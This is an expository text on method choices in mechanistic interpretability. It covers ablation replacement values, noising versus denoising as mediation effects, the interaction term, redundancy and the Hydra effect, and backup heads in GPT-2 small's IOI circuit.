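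Which method is more principled depends on the claim being tested. Resampling from a matched prompt suits claims about how the difference between two prompts travels through the network, because it inserts exactly the information the researcher wants to follow. Optimal ablation suits claims about how much a task depends on the information a component conveys. An engineer who wants to delete a head to save computation needs zero ablation, because deleting a head is equivalent to setting its output to zero.

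### Settings, samples and metrics

Later studies also varied things other than the replacement value. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) first computes exact effects in GPT-2 small. The effect of a single connection varied so much between prompts that its standard deviation was often close to half its average. The paper then turns to EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of many patches from gradients (how the output responds to small changes) instead of running every patch.

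For three tasks and three models, Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two of these circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

They also changed the settings while keeping the prompts fixed. One task was to complete sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a search that used averages as replacements found a circuit of 28 connections. The search found 16 connections when it used activations from matched prompts instead, and the reported overlap implies that all 16 were among the 28. When the researchers also combined the scores across prompts using the median instead of the sum, the search found 10 connections, only 3 of them among the 28. Each circuit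 disagreed with the full network's answer on about a fifth of the prompts, so this test gave no reason to prefer one of them. Some of the variation may come from errors in the fast estimates rather than from the network.

Researchers who intervene with noise must also choose its strength. Méloux and colleagues varied the strength from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the resulting circuits changed with it, most erratically at around 0.2. They recommend reporting results for a range of strengths, since changing the amount of noise changes the experimental question.

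The largest such comparison, by Mahale (2026) in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent auditors would describe the same network in the same way. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and converted each resulting circuit into a standard description of its size and location in the network. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 41% produced a large one concentrated in the early layers, and 28% a small one in the late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different descriptions 73% of the time.

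That figure exaggerates the disagreement about mechanisms, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if a circuit of 10,000 connections contains all of a circuit of 10, the two share only 0.1% of their combined connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at their location, the descriptions differed 27% of the time. That is still a lot for an audit, although it comes from a single model and task.

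Agreeing on an ablation method would have lowered the 73% only to 70%, while agreeing on a metric would have lowered it to 59%. The four metrics also differed in how often they produced any circuit, and one of them accounted for 52% of the results.

### When the choice makes little difference

Suppose the output is a linear function of the component's activation, Y = m·a + b. Mean ablation changes the output by m(μ − h), where μ is the average activation. Resampling from random prompts changes it by m(h′ − h), which averages to the same amount. Zero ablation changes it by −m·h, which is also the same if μ is zero. Li and Janson also show that in the linear case, the mean is the best constant when the loss is the squared error. The methods gave different results for |h − 4| because its graph bends at 4, between the two values of h.

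In some newer models, average activations are often near zero, so replacing an activation with its mean is almost the same as replacing it with zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much zero and mean ablation of selected units reduced performance on grammar tests. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were tiny, the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Much of the evidence that the choice of replacement value matters comes from GPT-2 small, so it may overstate the difference between zero and mean ablation in other models.

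Results for larger models fit this explanation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by only about 6 points.

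Even in GPT-2 small, a conclusion sometimes holds across replacement values because it concerns the order of the effects, not their size. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked groups of components by their influence on factual recall, and the first MLP layer came top with zero ablation, mean ablation and swapped activations.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) is the broadest check of whether this choice matters, covering six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Its main finding was that circuits made of heads and MLP layers are not specific to a task. With zero ablation, removing a task's own circuit, found by EAP-IG, reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With mean ablation the gap was 1.6 points, so the conclusion still held. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations had a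 correlation of 0.97 for these circuits and 0.86 for circuits made of individual neurons, which were much more specific to their tasks.

Li and Subramani reran their tests with a different replacement value but kept the circuits they had already found. The method used to find the circuits affected the results much more than the replacement value did. They compared EAP-IG with RelP, another fast approximation to patching, and measured how much more accuracy a model lost without the circuit than without a random set of components of the same size. For circuits of heads and MLP layers found by EAP-IG, this extra loss averaged 56% of the original accuracy with zero ablation and 59% with mean ablation. For those found by RelP, it averaged 11% and 14%. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

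## Why restoring and corrupting an activation give different results

After choosing a value to insert, a researcher also has to choose which run to insert it into. In the example with Mary and John, noising one head (putting its corrupted activation into the clean run) lowered the logit difference by 1.4. Denoising the same head (putting its clean activation into the corrupted run) often doesn't raise the logit difference by the same amount. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the reason from mediation analysis, the part of causal inference that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

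### Four runs of the network

Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one. M is the component under study, and M(a) and M(a′) are its activations on those inputs. Y(a) is the output measure in the ordinary clean run, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the same measure when the network runs on the clean input but M has its corrupted activation. Combining each input with each activation gives four possible runs. The logit differences below continue the earlier example, and the figure for denoising is also invented.

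| Run | Input | Head's activation | Notation | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(a) | 3.6 |
| Noised | clean | corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) | 2.2 |
| Denoised | corrupted | clean | Y(a′, M(a)) | −0.9 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(a′) | −3.4 |

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = −0.9 − (−3.4) = 2.5.

Noising measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect:

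NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 3.6 − 2.2 = 1.4.

Both formulas compare the head's clean activation with its corrupted one. For the PIE the rest of the network is working on the corrupted sentence, and for the NIE it is working on the clean sentence. Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction effect, the part of the head's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network:

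INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 3.6 + 0.9 − 2.2 − 3.4 = −1.1.

So NIE = PIE + INT. The total effect of changing the sentence is the sum of PIE, INT and the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′). PDE is the change in Y when the network gets the clean sentence but the head keeps its corrupted activation. Here PDE is 5.6, so the total effect is PIE + PDE + INT = 2.5 + 5.6 − 1.1 = 7.0.

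In medicine, the two mixed runs are difficult to carry out. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrow an example from Pearl in which a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To find Y(a, M(a′)) for one patient, a doctor would have to give her the drug and exactly as much aspirin as she would have taken without it. Nobody knows that amount, so epidemiologists need extra assumptions to separate the effects. With a network, a researcher can read M(a′) from a saved run and compute all four terms of INT exactly.

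The names are confusing. Pearl's original natural indirect effect is the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. Vig and colleagues also measured an effect of this form, and so does *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), which calls it the "causal indirect effect". Most newer work on circuits uses noising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score other models' answers, uses noising by default and describes denoising as "the symmetric choice". The procedures are symmetric, but they estimate different quantities, so two papers that both report an "indirect effect" may not have measured the same thing.

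### AND gates and OR gates

The difference is largest in simple logic gates. Suppose the input is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and both the component M and the rest of the network, B, copy the input.

| Output | Clean | Denoised (M = 1, B = 0) | Noised (M = 0, B = 1) | Corrupted | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
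| M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An AND gate needs both inputs to be 1. Restoring M alone has no effect because B is still 0, while corrupting M alone switches the gate off. An OR gate needs only one input, so restoring M is enough to switch it on, and corrupting M has no effect because B is still 1. A researcher who only restored activations (denoising) would conclude that M plays no part in the AND gate, and one who only corrupted them (noising) would conclude the same about the OR gate. When the output is a plain sum of the inputs, both methods give the same answer.

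AND gates also occur in medicine. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates a protein and then works with it to fight a disease. Neither the drug nor the protein works alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, and the whole benefit comes from their interaction.

Heimersheim and Nanda described this pattern for activation patching in 2024 and illustrated it with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the network needs the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words, but denoising identifies only the neuron.

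They say that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. "Sufficient" has a weak meaning here. The neuron reached its clean activation only because of the head's output on the clean prompt, so restoring that activation also restores what the head contributed through the neuron.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small once by noising and once by denoising, then used the results to classify its connections. They assigned a connection to an AND gate if only noising found it, to an OR gate if only denoising found it, and to a sum if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For the supposed AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For the OR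 gates, removing one did little damage. For the sums, removing a second did considerably more damage than removing one.

These results fit the theory, but the sorting depends on how many connections each search returns. If the noising search returns many more than the denoising search, some parts of sums will look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two numbers about equal, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee correct sorting. Real components also rarely behave like exact gates. INT can take any value, so it can describe a component that is only partly redundant.

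### Why every component has a bypass

The effects can interact only if the input can reach the output without passing through M. Researchers have to investigate whether such a route exists in a drug study, but a transformer always has one, because each head and MLP layer adds its output to a residual stream that also carries information past that component.

After the attention part of a layer, the stream is a sum. Call the output of the head under study h, and the rest of the sum r. Patching replaces h with its value from the other run and leaves r as it was. The later layers receive only the sum, so the output is some function Ψ(r + h). With r′ and h′ for the values on the corrupted input, the interaction effect is

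INT = [Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′)] − [Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′)].

Each bracket contains the effect of the same step, from h′ to h, but the steps start from different places. If Ψ were linear, the step would have the same effect everywhere and INT would be zero. The later layers contain neurons, softmax functions and other nonlinear operations, so the effect can depend on where the step starts.

For example, suppose r and h are single numbers and Ψ(z) = z². Let r = 3 and h = 2 on the clean input, and let both be zero on the corrupted one. Then INT = (25 − 9) − (4 − 0) = 12. This is the change in h (2) times the change in r (3) times the second derivative of z² (2), which measures how sharply the curve bends.

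In a real network the activations are vectors and the curvature varies from place to place, so the product becomes an upper limit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|INT| ≤ ‖h − h′‖ × ‖r − r′‖ × C,

where the first two factors are the lengths of the two changes and C is the greatest curvature of Ψ in the region between the four runs. Finding C for a large network would be harder than running the four runs and computing INT directly, so the bound is useful mainly as an explanation of when interactions are likely to be small.

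INT is therefore zero if either the component or everything that bypasses it has the same activation on both inputs. It is also zero if the two changes have separate effects that add up, as in M + B. Patching the whole residual stream at every position leaves no bypass, so noising and denoising agree, but such a patch doesn't show which component matters.

The theory also accounts for an early result. Vig and colleagues found that the total effect of changing gender on a model's choice of pronoun was roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising in such a nonlinear network. If the total equals this sum, INT is zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that in one of the datasets the two prompts differed by a single pronoun, which would have kept both distances short.

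They also moved the activations of six heads in GPT-2 small gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found similar straight-line responses in later units when they gradually changed a neuron's activation. A straight-line response can still involve an interaction. If the output is M × B, for example, it changes linearly with M, but the slope is B, so the effect of changing M depends on B.

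### How much the rankings disagree

Researchers usually patch every head and then study those with the largest effects, so the heads' ranking matters more than their exact effect sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by average NIE and by average PIE, using real patches rather than fast approximations. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

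For GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural or vice versa. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it replaced them with three new names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". It was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on a task about completing a year with a later one. Some larger models had even lower correlations. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on the IOI task with three new names was 0.15, so a head's rank in one direction gave almost no information about its rank in the other.

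Results for the individual heads of GPT-2 small explain such figures. The results are averages over 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a prompt containing three new names. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so head 9.9 is in the tenth layer.

| Head | Role in the circuit | PIE | Rank by PIE | NIE | Rank by NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
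| 9.6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| 8.6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |

Corrupting head 8.6 in the clean run has the largest effect of all 144 heads, but restoring it in the corrupted run has almost none. The corrupted prompt normally contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring the head's signal to ignore "John" still leaves the copying heads with no "Mary" to copy. The signal works only together with the clean names, like one input of an AND gate. By contrast, the output of head 9.9 on the clean prompt already favours "Mary", so restoring it in the corrupted run raises "Mary" directly. Corrupting head 9.9 in the clean run has a much smaller effect, probably in part because other heads compensate.

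Neither ranking would have recovered Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine that help detect the repeated name, but leave out head 9.6, one of the three name movers. The top 26 by denoising include all three name movers, but only one of those nine heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts. Another possible reason follows from the formula. In the Mary and John example, either sentence could serve as the clean one. Swapping them changes the right answer to "John" and reverses the sign of every logit difference. The old denoising run becomes the noising run, so the NIE becomes 2.5, the PIE becomes 1.4, and INT changes from −1.1 to +1.1. Averaged over both orders, the NIE and the PIE are both 1.95 and INT is zero, although the interaction is substantial in each order.

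Pairs with swapped names can be reversed in this way, as can singular and plural sentences, but not pairs with three new names or those of the year task, where the corrupted prompt always has a year ending in 01. If a dataset contains both orders about equally often, as drawing the names at random should ensure, its average rankings will agree even if the heads interact strongly. The values of 0.919 and 0.996 are therefore weak evidence that interactions are small on individual prompts. Researchers could measure the size of these interactions by averaging the absolute value of INT, which does not cancel.

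Another reason the low correlations may exaggerate the disagreement is that rank correlation gives equal weight to every head, and most heads do little on any one task. A tiny interaction can reorder heads whose effects are all close to zero. A larger model probably has more such heads (GPT-2 medium has 384 heads in total), so part of the drop to 0.15 may come from reordering heads that nobody would have put in a circuit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the table shows that the two directions disagree about the most important heads in GPT-2 small.

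### Networks in which the problem hardly occurs

Researchers often use transformers compiled with Tracr to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect (INT) in 129 such transformers. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 in size for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

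Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations combines that output with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts.

In most of these programs, noising and denoising give practically the same result, so a search method that relies on only one of them scores no worse. A perfect score would therefore not show that the method can handle the AND and OR patterns of a trained language model. A simple improvement would be to report results separately for the 30 programs that have interactions.

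### Is the interaction worth reporting?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT as a diagnostic, a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components. They advise against subtracting INT to correct the results of noising and then ranking components by PIE, because this would hide heads like 5.5 and 8.6.

They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that doctors can learn from an interaction that statisticians tend to treat as a nuisance. In one of their examples, acid reflux inflames the gullet, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. Without the reflux, the inflammation heals and does no further harm, so the effect is pure interaction. High doses of radiation permanently damage the reproductive organs and cause infertility even after the exposure ends, which is a pure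 indirect effect. Removing the cause after the damage has begun therefore helps in the reflux case but not in the radiation case.

The advice is sound and takes little compute to follow. A study that has already noised all 144 heads of GPT-2 small needs only another 144 patched runs per prompt pair to denoise them as well. The reversal of the Mary and John sentences also supports the advice, because swapping the prompts swaps the NIE and the PIE. Each is therefore the head's effect in one particular context, not its true effect with the interaction removed, and reporting both is more honest than choosing one.

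INT is harder to interpret than to compute, however, because its value depends on the choice of corrupted prompt and on the output measure, and its sign can depend on which prompt counts as clean. Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit difference between two possible answers, which is 0 in the corrupted run. The four runs give 0, 2, 2 and 4, so INT is zero. As probabilities of the right answer, the same runs give 50%, 88%, 88% and 98%. Denoising one component then gains 38 percentage points, noising it loses 10, and INT is −28 points. The components appear partly redundant only because a probability can't rise above 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the same addition to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where it starts. An interaction measured in probabilities, as in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, may therefore be due more to the scale than to the network.

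Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match the values of INT to the roles of heads in the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues had already worked out those roles by ablating whole groups of heads. Most studies don't have that information. Even with the roles known, the sign of INT was ambiguous, because it is positive both for the heads that detect the repeated name and for two heads that push the network towards the wrong name.

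There is also little evidence so far that measuring both directions leads to better circuits. Chen and colleagues combined the two and found circuits whose removal damaged the network's performance more than removing circuits found by noising alone. But the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the behaviour by themselves. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) trained a search method that scores sets of heads, and it did at least as well with noising alone as with both directions. INT is more useful for deciding how far to trust a component's score. A large value indicates that the score would change in another context, but it does not show which other components are responsible, because INT compares the component with the rest of the network as a whole.

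## Redundant causes and compensation

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it alone. A simple counterfactual test counts an event as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. By that test, neither throw caused the bottle to break, because the other would have broken it anyway. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself.

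The test defines a cause wrongly, and better access to the scene can't fix that. Someone able to replay the scene could remove each rock in turn, see the bottle break both times, and correctly record an effect of zero for each rock.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time miss redundant components. Suppose two neurons feed a later neuron whose activation can't exceed 1. The later neuron's activation is 0.02 when neither is active, 0.98 when one is, and almost exactly 1 when both are. If both are active, ablating either one lowers the later neuron's activation by only 0.02, so a search that tests them one at a time would probably discard both, although ablating them together lowers it by 0.98.

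Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the search would consistently miss the more redundant kinds, which is a concern even for researchers who might accept missing a few components to keep the search manageable.

A related problem is preemption, in which one cause stops another from acting. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, his throw has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. In 2024, Mueller knew of examples of preemption in large language models but no confirmed examples of overdetermination. Components that do the same job usually add to each other's effects, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

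### Dependence along a chain

Mueller also warns against assuming that if C depends on B, and B depends on A, then C depends on A. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. His survival depended on ducking, and his ducking depended on the boulder, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

A network can have the same structure. Let A copy an input of 1, let B copy A, and let the output be 1 − A + B.

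| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If component A raises the output through component B and directly lowers it by the same amount, the two effects cancel. Setting A to 0 then leaves the output at 1, even though B depends on A and the output depends on B. A chain of arrows in a circuit diagram is therefore not enough to show that the first component affects the output.

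If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C also depends on A, provided that every route from A to C passes through B and A can give B any of its possible values. Mueller expects neurons and attention heads to meet these conditions rarely, because they usually have many routes to the output.

Keeping only the components that affect the output can also hide how the network produces an intermediate result. Mueller examined a published circuit for continuing a numbered list in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next number, but showed nothing leading into it. Mueller then searched for causes of that feature's activation instead of causes of the output, and found a chain that ran from features that respond to particular numbers, to features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

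### Holding other variables at their actual values

An actual cause is something that caused a particular event, such as this bottle breaking. The most influential definition comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give the version they consider easiest to work with, in which X is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

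- X and the outcome both happened.
- There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
- No smaller part of X meets the previous condition.

In the version where Suzy's rock arrives first, the model needs variables for whether each person throws and whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, so W can contain "Billy's rock hits", held at "no". If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same argument fails for Billy, because it would require holding "Suzy's rock hits" at "no", and her rock did hit.

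When the rocks arrive together, no choice of W makes either throw a cause by itself. The pair of throws meets all three conditions, so the pair is the cause and each throw is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition allowed holding some variables at values they did not actually have, which made each throw a cause by itself.

This flexibility makes the answer depend on which variables are in the model. Without the variables for hitting the bottle, the two stories have identical equations, so nothing distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Searching for W is also difficult because there are so many possible sets of components. Holding W fixed can also create strange situations, such as one where an accurate throw at an intact bottle misses.

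### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported what looked like preemption in Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time at the last word, using activations from 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the intact network's most probable next token.

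They compared each layer's total effect on this logit, which includes the responses of later layers, with its direct effect, which is the change when everything else keeps its ordinary value. Measuring the direct effect amounts to putting every other component in W. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. But the total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts.

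In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to contribute more to the logit of the leading token. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less than before. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the ablated layer's lost contribution. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response.

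Wang and colleagues had suspected that such behaviour came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues were surprised that a network would use capacity to protect against ablation, which never happens in ordinary use.

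### Compensation or artefact?

Some of this apparent compensation may not protect anything. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the possibility with a component x that normally equals the input u, and an output y = x + f, where f is a later component that responds to x. They give two versions of f:

| Version | f in the ordinary run | y in the ordinary run | f when x is set to 0 | y when x is set to 0 |
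|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u | u |

In both versions, x has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero. Under self-repair, f takes over x's function when x is removed, whereas under erasure, f was already cancelling x and stops once x is gone. As in the boulder example, two routes cancel. A researcher can tell the versions apart only by looking at what f does in the ordinary run.

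In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Later components often compensated for part of the loss, but the amount varied widely. On some tokens they more than made up for it, so the network did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that networks have dedicated mechanisms for compensating when a head is removed, but part of the compensation came from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a logit of 11, and removing it makes the stream 5% smaller. Dividing by the smaller size raises the remaining 10 to about 10.5, so the logit falls by only about 0.5. On average, this rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication.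 Zero ablation can make the problem worse. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling could compensate, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been raising that logit.

Researchers have also found erasure in individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net effect is to raise the logit by 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The network appears to repair 70% of the damage because the head's direct effect of 1 is larger than its net effect.

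Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair works this way. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons gradually from their ordinary activation (λ = 1) to their activation on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict. A unit that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise. Most units instead followed a straight line,

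E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the main neurons. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so their contribution rose steadily as the main signal weakened. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

The straight lines are good evidence against an emergency switch in these models, but they come from one task and from units chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The claim that the response exists before the ablation is less surprising than it sounds. Ablation never changes the weights of later layers, so any compensation must come from functions the network already had.

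Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty when they intervene on the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly when scientists briefly silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. Silencing the region impaired singing partly by disturbing other brain areas. Ablating an attention head likewise measures both what the head did and how the rest of the network responds to the change.

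### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found compensation in the IOI circuit before anyone called it the Hydra effect. They ablated the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and looked for other heads that directly affected the answer. Eight heads passed their threshold, and they called these backup name movers. Only four behaved much like the original name movers.

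Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these heads compensate. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their ordinary outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. Removing the name movers therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.28 if the backups can compensate and by about 0.85 if they can't. This is in effect a graded version of the Halpern–Pearl test, with the backups as W. About 80% of the backups' growth in importance remained when the researchers held LayerNorm's divisor fixed, so rescaling was not the main cause of that growth.

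The "backup" heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact network, so they do not act only when other heads fail. Rushing and Nanda also observed some of them copying names in ordinary text. They suggest that both groups of heads respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers usually respond first and remove the signal. If so, the backups are ordinary name-copying heads that contribute less on this task.

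Scoring heads one at a time tends to miss backup heads, because ablating a backup does little damage while the name movers still work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the four backups most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. They interpret this as a negative interaction, meaning that these heads matter less when the rest of the network runs on the clean sentence.

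Yet for three of these four heads, ablation had almost the same effect with or without the name movers. Head 10.2, whose overall interaction was close to zero, behaved more like a true backup, because its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. The effect of head 11.2 even changed sign, from −0.36 in the intact network, where the head favoured the wrong name, to +0.24 without the name movers.

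Even more oddly, ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit's 26. Replacing the 26 heads' outputs with those from a sentence with three new names lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while doing the same to all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences can't explain the result.

The reason is that the other 118 heads have opposite effects in the two situations. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so they had been pushing the output towards the wrong name. This may be because they still process the original sentence, in which "John" appears twice. The damage from an ablation therefore doesn't always grow with the number of components removed, and a large drop after removing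 a circuit partly reflects what the remaining heads do without it.

### Enough to change an answer, but not needed for it

Patching and ablation can disagree about a component even when nothing compensates for its loss. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network whose components only add to a score. A positive score means answer A, and a negative score means answer B. Component i contributes βᵢαᵢ(x), where αᵢ(x) is how active it is on prompt x and βᵢ is a fixed weight. On a prompt x_B, whose right answer is B, the two interventions change the score by

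patching from x_A: βᵢ[αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)]

ablation: −βᵢαᵢ(x_B).

Patching depends on the difference between the component's activity on the two prompts, while ablation depends only on its activity on x_B. Neither quantity sets a limit on the other. Khemais's example, here with two components, gives each a contribution of 1 on x_A and −0.5 on x_B:

| Run on x_B | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Answer |
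|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Component 1 patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Component 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |

Patching either component is sufficient to change the answer, but neither is necessary for the original answer. Conversely, if a component contributes the same amount on both prompts, patching it does nothing, but ablating it may change the answer.

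The theorem partly restates the problem of choosing a replacement value, because patching inserts the value from another prompt and ablation inserts zero. It is still a useful warning that a large effect from patching a head and a small one from ablating it don't establish that other heads compensated, because component 2 never changes in this example. *Beyond Importance* likewise reports that inserting the wrong content can disrupt a trained model much more than removing the content.

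The result is exact only if removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. In small transformers that Khemais trained on an artificial task, the additive model's predictions became less accurate as the interactions between components grew.

### Testing sets of components

The obvious remedy for redundancy is to ablate components together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set is the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67,108,837 interaction terms. One run is enough to measure their total for a given set and prompt, but the full model has too many combinations of heads to find the right set by testing each one.

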